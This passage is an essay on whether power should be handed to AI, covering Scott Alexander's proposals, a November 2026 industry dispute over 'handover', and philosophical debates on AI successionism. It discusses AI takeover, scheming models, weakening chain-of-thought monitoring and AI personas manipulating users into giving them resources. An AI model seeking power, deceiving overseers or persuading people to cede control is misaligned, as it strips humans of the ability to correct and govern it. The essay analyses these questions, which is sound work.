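Alexander believes the state is only a service provider, and that automating it is therefore no stranger than automating rubbish collection, which cities would give to robots if robots did it more cleanly and safely than people. He sees no reason to exempt the president, whom he regards as only a public servant. He thinks handing power to AI sounds absurd mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life and want one of their own at the top.

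He also thinks AI will make human rulers more dangerous. Democratic leaders who would like to be tyrants can't seize power today, because they need workers for the economy and soldiers for the army, and both groups would turn against them. Once AI can do both jobs, a handful of officials could seize power without anyone else's cooperation. With sufficiently advanced technology they might keep it forever, for instance by controlling people's minds, so defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt.

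Alexander doubts that the usual checks would help. A president who alone commands the AI soldiers can stage a coup. If the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also approve every order, they and the president can stage one together. In theory, voters could approve each military order themselves with private digital keys, but he thinks no country is likely to set this up.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the same danger. He adds in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed people willing to pay taxes, and that a government funded by the output of data centres would not need them. But he thinks no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would be worth the loss of individual autonomy, and he wants to redesign free societies so that people keep their power. So it is possible to accept Alexander's account of the danger and reject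 his remedy.

### From loyal soldiers to "God"

Alexander offers five proposals, from weakest to strongest. The first three and the last show how far the idea stretches.

He calls the weakest one "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. AI soldiers would be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group, while humans went on making the laws. Alexander counts this as a form of handover because the government would ultimately depend on the machines' belief in democracy, but he points out that it already depends on human soldiers' belief in it. Engineers would have to give the machines a lasting commitment to democracy, and the machines would have to recognise a real attack on it. The Turkish precedent is not entirely reassuring, since the army overthrew elected governments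 in 1960 and 1980, each time claiming to protect the republic.

"President Claude" goes further. Alexander imagines that the soldiers are loyal but that psychopaths keep winning elections with AI-optimised propaganda and sharing the proceeds with corrupt friends. A constitutional amendment then lets an AI run for president, and the 2028 candidates are JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The AI is smarter than the others, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, takes advice when it should and agrees with you more than any of them do. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it. Voting for it would make sense only if that whole description were true and voters had good grounds for believing it. But if propaganda can sway voters as easily as Alexander fears, their choice of an AI president wouldn't show that they had judged it well.

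The third proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", gives every citizen an AI representative, because elected politicians may be corrupt or out of touch and ordinary voters lack the time to study complicated laws. In Alexander's example, an interest group in California might propose a ballot measure called the "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and ten billion dollars on the group itself. Citizens would train their AIs by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a pundit and listing their disagreements. Each AI would then vote as its citizen would if better informed and willing to negotiate for thousands of hours, and the citizen could always override it. The AI would have to be faithful to one particular person and guess what that person would think after learning much more. There are many ways to make that guess, as Gloor objected to Metzinger's thought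 experiment.

Alexander's last proposal is called "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction as well as its own. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the proposal in *Handing over humanity* and thinks it is the one he favours, though she isn't sure. The AI's alignment would have to be right the first time, since no election or override would remain to correct a mistake. This arrangement would differ from the strong form of control successionism only in the AI's concern for human interests.

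### Whether people could check the AI first

Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. In a presidential debate, an AI that fits Alexander's description of Claude 10 would give the same answers as one that only pretends to fit it.

Alexander expects readers to suspect a hidden flaw, and asks them not to be so cynical. He argues that a woodworking machine can cut a far straighter edge than any carpenter, so perhaps an AI could also lack its makers' moral failings. He is right that machines can be better than the people who build them, but no tool lets us check an AI's motives the way a set square lets anyone check a right angle.

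*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives some idea of what people would need to check before deferring to AIs. Deferring here means letting AIs make strategic decisions, manage outside risks and do nearly all the work of building their successors. The AIs must not be scheming against people, and they must be aligned and competent enough for those tasks. The post recommends deferring only to systems slightly more capable than the work requires. Redwood doesn't regard permanent human control as a safe alternative, because it expects control to become infeasible once AIs are capable enough.

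Developers don't claim to have met these conditions. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that researchers now monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

None of this refutes Alexander's conditional claim, since he assumes alignment in every proposal. But how sure people should be of alignment before they hand over power depends on how bad they expect human government to be. Suppose an aligned AI government is worth 80, a deceptive one is worth nothing and human government is worth 60. Handover is then worth the risk only if the AI is at least 75% likely to be aligned. If the threat of a permanent human dictatorship lowers the value of human government to 40, a 50% chance is enough. The numbers are invented,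 but they illustrate how distrust of humans can lead a careful person to accept weaker evidence that an AI is aligned. They also leave out the option of waiting for better evidence, which might be worth more than either choice.

### Taking the power back

Voters can remove a bad president, but if an AI controlled the army and could outthink everyone, they could remove it only if it cooperated. Alexander accepts that relying on AI soldiers would be harder to reverse than relying on human ones. But a human dictator with a robot army might be just as permanent, so refusing to hand over power could also lead to an irreversible mistake. Irreversibility is a much stronger objection to "God" than to an AI president with a fixed term, provided the soldiers would enforce the end of that term.

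People can also lose power without deciding to give it up. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as his personal view, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can. Human managers only slow the business down, so its owners have every reason to let the AI systems run it. If the same thing happens across the world economy, humans will lose their primacy in commerce even though nobody voted for that. The override in the Parliament of Angels could weaken in a similar way. A citizen who hasn't followed the negotiations for ten years still has the right to overrule her representative, but she may have no idea when to use it.

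### Having a say

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to government by AI even if it would perform well. He notes that since ancient Greece and Rome, defenders of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security even if it were true. He believes his argument applies word for word to government by AI.

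Alexander can partly answer this because his AI president would have to win an election and his AI representatives would be accountable to individual citizens, so neither would be an autocrat in the usual sense. An AI "God" is harder to defend, and Teslo asks at what point most of humanity would get to consent to such a regime.

Alexander suggests that people who reject an AI president may simply want a leader who resembles them, and he reminds white Americans who voted for Barack Obama that this didn't matter to them then. But someone may not care what the president looks like and still want a vote that counts. If a woman's parents chose her job, her home and her husband, and chose all of them well, most people would still think she was missing something important. How much this matters depends on the alternative. Alexander expects that fifty more years of political decline at the recent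 pace would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation, and few people would accept that to keep governing themselves. Amodei's "never" seems too strong if self-government would lead to one of those outcomes, but Alexander offers no detailed argument for his forecast.

Ball made a different case for human rule in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. He argued that humans have earned a claim to keep running civilisation because they built it, and he called this attitude "human chauvinism". A student review, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, agrees that humans should keep control but criticises how Ball would ensure this. According to the reviewer, Ball was willing to restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. If that is accurate, his way of preventing AI rule could give a small group of people the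 kind of power that Alexander fears.

Forethought defends handing power to AIs that reflect well on moral questions, because it expects such AIs to avoid terrible moral mistakes. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by saying that the default future might disenfranchise far more beings, many of them digital minds. Someone who puts human interests first, as Alexander does, can't rely heavily on that answer.

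### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became a public quarrel between companies on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Mills gave no figure for how many employees thought this, and their opinions would not amount to company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

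Executives at rival companies objected on the record to handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier in the month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Business Today reported that he also said he and Brockman strongly disagreed with a gradual handover, and that companies would have to prevent both accidental and intentional transfers of control. Mills noted that critics had not named Anthropic.

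Ball's essay uses the term "silent consensus" for the expectation that human primacy will end. He told Mills that this was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that only some of the people who hold it think that outcome is good. People can expect an outcome and dread it, so even if Ball is right about how common the view is, he hasn't shown that most of these people support handover.

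Mills also collected Amodei's public statements. In February he told the *New York Times* that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. He has said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has said that humans will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. Mills added a product slide from several years ago, made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

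Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Automating such tasks could save many lives, he wrote, but people might want to slow it where it threatened jobs, or limit AI's role in building the next generation of AI. He accused some rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

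Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that these were the CEO's most significant public remarks since Anthropic went public the week before. His rivals also had interests at stake, since some AI leaders privately feared that talk of giving up control would feed a public backlash.

Amodei defended his earlier remark about weapons, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reported that he did not address his earlier remarks. He pointed out that Anthropic had refused to allow its existing models in autonomous weapons, even under threat of legal sanctions. He did not discuss his remark about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, which he had presented only as a possibility. That remark is the hardest to treat as describing a mere task, because deciding who gets what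 is a large part of what governments do.

His distinction is reasonable but may be hard to maintain. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate who governs from who does the work. In Ball's imaginary company, each step automates a task, and by the end no human is in charge.

*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, also denied and disavowed the silent consensus. On 5 December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been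 much more explicit. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's impression, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay.

### What the laboratories propose instead

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, examined the dispute on 4 December in *Being Against Handoverism*. He found Axios's framing uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they let it write code. He also thought Amodei's reply matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest he could find to contrary evidence was a 2023 slide, which he doubted the company had fully approved.

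His main complaint, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan", applies to every leading laboratory. He thinks most of them know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better to offer. They talk about democracy and hope that people, with help from wiser AIs, will work something out. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than handover is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

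Some people at the laboratories have made more definite proposals. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wants humans to use AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks the present path leads to a quick loss of control, and Mowshowitz objects that the proposal needs a limit on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which lays out five things that AI legislation should include. So "no plan" is too harsh if it means nobody has made proposals, but fairer if it means nobody has explained how voters and legislators would keep real authority over systems that understand the world far better than they do.

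### Complacency or another answer to the same danger

Alexander proposes handover as a different answer to the danger, and only if the AI is aligned. He fears permanent tyranny and thinks AI could cause it. Mowshowitz disagrees with his tactics in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but acknowledges that he still supports campaigning for a worldwide pause in AI development. SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", relies on individual companies, employees and countries stopping even if others continue. Alexander objects to it because he thinks a pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and he wants the developers who carry on to care about alignment. He may be wrong about that, but he is still trying to reduce the danger.

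Supporters of handing power to aligned AI have reason to demand more of alignment research than other people do, because an AI that governs people has to stay trustworthy after their supervision ends. An AI that people can switch off only has to be safe enough to use under supervision. Supporters become complacent if they treat alignment as a formality and rely on contempt for politicians instead of evidence about the AI.

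Resignation is more worrying. Teslo's essay opens with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he would prefer a different outcome, but nobody could stop superintelligence now and this was still better than everyone dying. He is helping to build something whose likely result he doesn't want, and unless he is right that his efforts can't make a difference, he fits the definition of complacency better than Alexander does. Low regard for human beings doesn't seem to be the cause, since he told her nothing about human failings. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. An enforceable agreement between the companies might help them stop, while a better opinion of humanity would do little.

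## How safety researchers defend human control without claiming that humans are good

People who work to prevent AI takeover rarely answer successionists by praising humanity. Some say they would gladly leave the future to strange new minds, but don't expect a misaligned AI to be such a mind or to create any. Others say that people are entitled to protect themselves and their children even if something better could replace them, or that nobody has the right to give away humanity's future. These replies rest on different premises, and a low opinion of human values weakens some much more than others.

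### Strange minds would be welcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the charge of bigotry years before Page made it against Musk. In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a critic who pictures a galactic civilisation of beings quite unlike us, absorbed in their own goals, and who is happy to let the future go its own way. Yudkowsky doesn't object to such a civilisation. He thinks that if things go right, the future will be interesting in ways people today couldn't understand, but he doesn't expect this to happen by itself.

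He argues that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it reliably inherits human "morals and metamorals" in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals, so his view allows the future to move beyond the moral opinions of 2009. He believes this because he considers human value fragile. He thinks losing even one part of it could leave the future "dull, flat, pointless, or empty", as a later LessWrong summary of the essay puts it. Intelligence alone doesn't supply these values, and he thinks an AI that lacked them would have no reason to acquire them later.

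Nate Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that cosmopolitan values are themselves human values, and that an AI won't have them unless something puts them there. Cosmopolitans, in his sense, care about minds of every kind and would count a universe of odd artificial creatures enjoying themselves as a success. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would take apart a wonderful alien civilisation as readily as ours. So a successionist who hopes for a universe of strange and happy minds has as much reason as anyone else to fear such an AI.

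Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree with Page that species doesn't matter in itself, but they disagree with him about what AI will be like. Evidence about AI could in principle change their minds.

Some of that evidence has appeared since Yudkowsky wrote in 2009, ten years before GPT-2. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects even misaligned AIs to have a great deal in common with us because developers now train AI on human writing. If he is right, a misaligned AI is more like a distorted copy of a human mind than a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

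This is a good objection to the word "arbitrary", but it doesn't show what a trained AI would care about. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* compares such systems to high-functioning psychopaths, who know how others expect them to behave and can act accordingly when it suits them, but don't care. A model that has read every novel about friendship certainly has the concept, but it may not value friendship, or may not go on valuing it when nobody is watching. Training on human data should still raise the chance that it does, so assuming that an AI will lack human values is less safe than it was in 2009.

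Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, agrees that AI won't acquire cosmopolitan values automatically, but disputes a claim that often accompanies this one, that AI will care so little about people that it kills them all. Humans care somewhat about what other creatures want, and he thinks an AI might too. This didn't reassure Soares, who wrote that he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI with a little kindness of this sort might improve people into something they never asked to become. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks that allowing one would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

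People also use "fragile" to mean different things. One LessWrong reviewer of a related debate pointed out that fragility measures sensitivity, so it depends on how someone changes the starting values and on what happens afterwards. Removing boredom from an AI that then gains unlimited power could be disastrous, but making an AI slightly too fond of tidiness probably wouldn't be if people could still correct it. Carlsmith observed in *An even deeper atheism* that anyone who thinks tiny differences are always ruinous has to explain why they trust other people.

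The cosmopolitan reply is compatible with a very low opinion of human conduct, because a species that recognizes its own bad behavior still has moral standards worth passing on. May condemned factory farming by human moral standards, and those standards are part of what Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit.

The reply fails if human values would turn out badly even after long reflection. If people would go on breeding animals for miserable lives on thousands of planets, however carefully they thought about it, the resulting universe full of suffering would be worse than a universe of paperclips, which has almost nothing of worth in it. Soares is more hopeful. He has said it shouldn't matter who oversees the arrival of powerful AI, because a good process would lead to much the same outcome without making anyone dictator for life. Someone defending him added that most people's selfish wishes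 concern their own lives, and that the universe has room to satisfy a great many of them. This is a reasonable answer to worries about selfishness but a poor one to worries about cruelty, because people could still farm animals within their own share of the universe.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay questioned his apparent view that the universe was lucky to have produced values like ours. The commenter suggested that a species first evolves some set of values and then decides that it likes them. Any intelligent species might therefore feel equally lucky. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he has only his own values to judge the future by. But then he can't prove to a neutral observer that human morals are the right ones to inherit.

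### A right to one's own slice of the universe

Some opponents of succession think people don't need to prove anything to a neutral observer. One of them tells a story in which a "forest successionist" offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that will have more of whatever a person walking there likes. The walker likes real plants, and tries to explain that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The successionist replies that advanced nanotechnology could supply more of all of that, and that the walker's attachment to real forests is backward.

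The story is about how hard it is to say what we value. If people can't list everything that is good about a forest, they are even less likely to manage it for love or happiness, and a machine that maximised whatever they did list might destroy the rest. The same writer applies this to people who say that complexity is what really matters. By one standard mathematical definition, random noise is the most complex thing. Entropy reaches its maximum when matter becomes a thin cloud of gas, and the writer thinks its opposite, negentropy, would peak in a motionless universe at absolute zero. Nobody wants any of these. If people who tried the improved version kept choosing it, that wouldn't prove much either, since people who were forced to take fentanyl might keep choosing fentanyl.

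Commenters thought the forest example was unfair, because plastic plants are obviously worse and a serious successionist would offer something better. One pointed out that many American forests are already replacements. Loggers have cut about 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, and an invasive fungus has almost wiped out the American chestnut in the East. The commenter asked why anyone should oppose a sudden change that could bring back the older, richer forests. This shows that attachment to things as they are isn't always wise, but it doesn't support replacing forests according to a formula. The story is therefore a good argument against maximising one crudely defined quantity, but a weak one against a successor that people had come to know and admire.

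The writer mainly recommends "a certain territoriality", which allows people to protect themselves, own their part of the universe and have goals without justifying them in objective terms. They and their descendants may go on living and holding power even if someone claims to have proved that something else would be better. Similarly, a family doesn't have to show that it makes the best use of its house, and a burglar isn't entitled to take the house even if he would use it better.

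Erik Hoel takes a more extreme view in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He holds that the future's moral worth depends on whether we find it recognisably human, and he treats this as a basic moral principle that needs no support from other goals. He reasons that the more future civilisations differ from people as they are now, the less we can use our ethics to judge them. For example, he asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. But if we can't use our ethics to judge such a civilisation, we can't conclude that it is worthless either. His argument supports caution about creating a future that we can't evaluate. His principle also depends on how much change makes a future unrecognisable, since a medieval peasant might barely recognise our present.

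Barnett, who rejects partiality towards humans, adds in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that anyone who wants to keep AIs as property should give an ethical reason other than that AIs aren't human. Defenders of territoriality could answer that they favour humans because of their relationship to them, not because of their species. Parents put their own children first without thinking that the neighbours' children matter less. But good parents don't lock up the neighbours' children, so this partiality gives people a reason to refuse to be replaced by AIs, not a reason to mistreat them.

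The hardest objection came from a commenter who asked why only humans should be territorial. The founders and employees of AI companies could protect their business and worldview in the same way and refuse to listen to arguments against building AI. An AI could then claim as much of the universe as it could reach. The commenter argued that if every party may pursue its own desires, the strongest will win, and that will eventually be the AI.

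This argument works against anyone who thinks people may do whatever serves their own goals, but it is weaker against a right with limits. Owning one house doesn't entitle anyone to the whole street, and a company that risks everyone's lives is going well beyond what it owns. On this reading, an AI might have a right to defend itself but not to take over. The commenter anticipated something like this and pointed out that humans could lose their influence gradually without anyone violating their property rights. For example, people could sell their land and shares to AI systems through a series of fair bargains, which a right to keep what one owns wouldn't prevent.

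Territoriality also permits people to care about their descendants without requiring it. One reader of the same essay wanted to go on living but felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. Another reader asked whether they would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot. The first reader replied that they planned to have no children and would rather spend the time on other things, including robots, though they didn't think existing robots were conscious. By the standards of the territorial argument, someone with this view isn't making a mistake. The argument offers strong protection to people alive now but fairly weak protection to the distant future.

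This reply holds up well even if human values are poor, since mediocre people are entitled to refuse to die for the benefit of better ones. Its limit is harm to others. One reader of Scott Alexander's 2024 essay on AI successors doesn't favour human extinction, but said they would if every human spent every day cutting up conscious dogs and chimpanzees and nothing else could stop it. Most people would at least hesitate to disagree. Anyone who thinks factory farming is comparable will want to know whether something short of extinction could end it, and appealing to a right to one's own territory doesn't settle that question.

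### Who is entitled to decide

A right to refuse replacement also raises the question of who could accept replacement for everyone. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mostly about how successionism spreads, but in an appendix Kulveit argues that it is wrong. He says most humans want their children to inherit the future, and successionists would deny them that. In his view, the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, and neither makes it right. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later.

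This argument for human control doesn't depend on humans being wise or kind. An electorate that keeps choosing bad governments doesn't give a stranger the right to abolish elections, even if the stranger would govern better. The argument also applies to people who would never abuse their power, because it concerns whether they were entitled to take it.

Keep The Future Human applies the same idea to governments. If humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. AI companies may therefore be helping to overthrow the world's governments, including their own, even if they don't intend to. The organisation calls it "deeply wrong" that nearly all of humanity has no say in the decision. It accepts that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be good for humans, but says it "wouldn't be our world". This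 makes self-determination another reason to object, in addition to the value of keeping options open.

Kulveit also thinks going extinct would betray the earlier generations who struggled and made sacrifices to get us here. This is his weakest point. Many of our ancestors also wanted us to keep their religion and obey their kings, and few people feel bound by those wishes. Gratitude may be a reason to take care of what they left, but it doesn't entitle them to overrule our decisions.

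Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, a chatbot model which nobody would want in charge of the world, had already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. More capable systems will be better at persuasion whether or not they know more about ethics. A majority vote for AI succession after years of conversation with persuasive AIs might therefore be another case of trickery.

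A person who thinks badly of humanity may still object that the people Kulveit wants to consult are the wrong ones, or at least not everyone who should be consulted. Slave owners couldn't make slavery legitimate by voting for it unanimously, and humans have never consulted farm animals about human rule. If people create conscious AIs, those AIs might have a similar complaint. This objection weakens the case for letting humans treat other beings as they please, but it hardly supports an AI takeover, because a misaligned AI wouldn't consult the animals either.

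Kulveit's other main argument does depend on what humans are like, or could become. He thinks individual people could be much smarter and wiser than they are now, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. A mature humanity might one day decide, after reflection, to hand control to something else. He distinguishes this from "handover to moloch", where "moloch" is some writers' name for destructive competition that none of the competitors want. He accuses many successionists of exploiting the confusion between the two by defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be desirable, then behaving as if they had shown that the kind we will get by default is good.

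One commenter, who favours a union of humans and AI, would like people to improve themselves first but considers this unrealistic. They point out that human biology changes far more slowly than AI, and that the world is still full of conflict decades after the United Nations was founded in 1945. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects human wisdom to improve faster than AI at the present pace. Kulveit's argument then supports slowing AI down, or using AI to help people think better before they make permanent decisions. Someone who believes humans would use the extra time badly, as Barnett seems inclined to, won't find the argument very convincing.

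Another commenter argued that human control might end in extinction anyway. If there are many cheap ways to destroy civilisation, people will soon find one, with or without AI. A powerful AI would be better at protecting itself than we are, so developing it would at least leave some intelligence in the solar system, and it might choose to protect us too. The commenter thinks a good future under unaided human control is much less likely than either a world with surviving AIs or an empty one.

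The argument relies on a lot of pessimism, including the assumption that people couldn't defend themselves with AI they still controlled. It also assumes that it's good for some intelligence to survive whatever that intelligence does, which Yudkowsky denies. An AI that feels nothing and makes paperclips would make the solar system no better. But the commenter does identify a weakness in the appeal to legitimacy, since humanity might not survive long enough to make a decision that rightfully belongs to it.

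### Accepting some successors and resisting others

Scott Alexander looked for a position between Page's and Musk's in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Should The Future Be Human?* He describes two futures. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams live peacefully alongside humans for a while, then leave to colonise the galaxy. They have political squabbles, build monuments to the great robots of the past, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and destroys all records of human history for their atoms. Alexander could accept the first, and he expects the default outcome to fall between the two.

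He also sets conditions about individuality and art, but he thinks a future without consciousness could be a total loss. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to replace us will have it, or it may belong to only a few kinds of processing. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs don't have.

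Alexander also rejects the popular hope that humans will avoid the choice by merging with AI. Surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants that. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone for about ten years, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time a true merger is possible, human parts will only slow the AI down. If he is right, people can't rely on a merger to keep decisions based on human values.

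Alexander then asks what people should do about an alien fleet coming to kill them and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would use a clever trick if it could stop them. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is more advanced, and that he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace us by force.

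One reader suspected that the example relies on intuitions about deterrence. Fighting invaders usually makes sense partly because it discourages the next invasion, but replacement by AI would happen only once. The reader offered a case in which a million people face extermination and have a 10% chance of saving themselves with a weapon that will certainly kill ten million others. On average the weapon would save 100,000 lives, and the reader thinks using it would be wrong. It does seem wrong, but the case shows only that victims may not do unlimited harm to bystanders. People who decline to build a dangerous AI, or who switch one off, aren't killing ten million bystanders, unless the AIs count as people and switching them off would kill them.

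Alexander's argument hardly depends on whether human values are good, because even people who behave badly have a right not to be murdered. The argument deliberately leaves room for peaceful replacement. But he insists that acceptable successors won't appear by default, and that building them takes the same work as building an AI that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. People could support that work whether they like or hate the idea of succession.

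Carlsmith also declines to treat AIs simply as enemies. In other essays from the series that includes *An even deeper atheism*, he notes that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, nicknamed Clippy, looks a lot like a total utilitarian, since each wants to fill the universe with copies of one ideal pattern. He worries that people who fear such a machine may come to resemble it, and advises them to be "nicer than Clippy". He wants people to draw on kindness, respect for boundaries and liberal tolerance in dealing with agents whose values differ from theirs, not just to leave AIs some spare matter and energy.

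People can tolerate others without surrendering to them. They can live peacefully next to neighbours whose religion they think is nonsense, and still lock the door and refuse to let those neighbours run the town by force. Under the same norms, it would be wrong for an AI to seize power or for humans to try to impose their own tastes on the whole universe. Carlsmith also considers the objection that the AIs might be "mere empty machines" with nothing inside to respect. That uncertainty affects what people owe an AI for its own sake, but keeping agreements with a powerful agent may be sensible whether or not it feels anything.

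Carlsmith also discusses C. S. Lewis, whose worry applies to human control itself. Lewis thought that humanity's growing power over nature was the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He thought one generation would eventually learn to shape human nature and would choose the values of everyone after it. People who keep control of AI could do this as easily as an AI could. Carlsmith's guest episode on Faggella's podcast is titled *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. A civilisation that keeps becoming wiser would at least leave later generations free to disagree with us.

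One of Faggella's sympathisers goes further and asks why people treat "humans or AI" as the main question. They would rather ask what kind of process should govern the future, how decentralised it should be, how much curiosity it should allow, and what would happen if human control caused enormous suffering among AIs. These are useful questions, and a defence of human control that refused to consider them would deserve some of the successionists' criticism. But people can keep asking them only if nobody has already taken the decision away from them.

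Sigal Samuel, the Vox writer who reported on Faggella's New York symposium, calls for "a new humanism before the 'AI successionists' win". Kulveit likewise wants "smart, viable pro-human ideologies". He warns that defences that rely on AI remaining less capable than people won't last. He also considers flat denials that AIs could be moral patients unsound, and expects AIs to undermine them by speaking up for themselves.

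This rules out much of the old case for human dignity, which often rested on humans being the only creatures that reason. Samuel's point that value is always value to someone suggests a better foundation, because it holds however badly humans have behaved and however clever their machines become. It must also hold for animals, and for AIs if they have experiences. Humanists who built on it would have to oppose factory farming as well as AI takeover, and May would have fewer objections to their view.

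## Which humans and which AI are being compared

Eric Dietrich judges humans by their record of slavery and mass extinction, and machines by a design that omits any tendency to do evil. Scott Alexander imagines an election in which four living politicians run against an AI that cannot lie and wants nothing for itself. Humans come off badly in both cases, but both compare real humans with imaginary AIs.

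Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies draw on this contrast. Some of the ideas he collects in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* belittle humanity, such as the idea that we are "just apes". Others raise the moral standing of the AI that would replace us, often with no account of what would make it valuable. Researchers who study AI as a source of moral advice face a similar complaint. Some of them imagine an adviser free of prejudice, emotion and limits on how much information it can take in. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that no adviser can embody fixed, universal principles, because people's moral values change with experience and culture.

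Alexander explicitly assumes that the AI is aligned, so the charge doesn't refute him. A claim about an ideal AI can be true, but it is a mistake to apply it to whatever AI the companies build.

### Fair pairs

A fair comparison puts humans and AIs under the same conditions. Which conditions matter depends on what someone is trying to decide:

- To choose an adviser or fill an ordinary job, compare the average human with the average AI.
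- To judge the very long run, compare what humans would want after long and careful reflection with what AIs would want after the same. Barnett asked for this when he said that humans would have to be likelier than misaligned AIs to reflect well.
- To judge a takeover, compare the humans who would seize power with the AIs that would seize power.

People who fear AI can also make an unfair comparison. They may compare a paperclip maximiser with a humanity that has ended war and factory farming and spent a thousand years thinking about what to do next. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought this was common. People ask what it would take for the future to go really well by their own standards, and the answer probably includes human control of AI. But someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average future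 in which humans control advanced AI with the average future in which AI controls itself. The participant wasn't confident that even the American government would use such control well.

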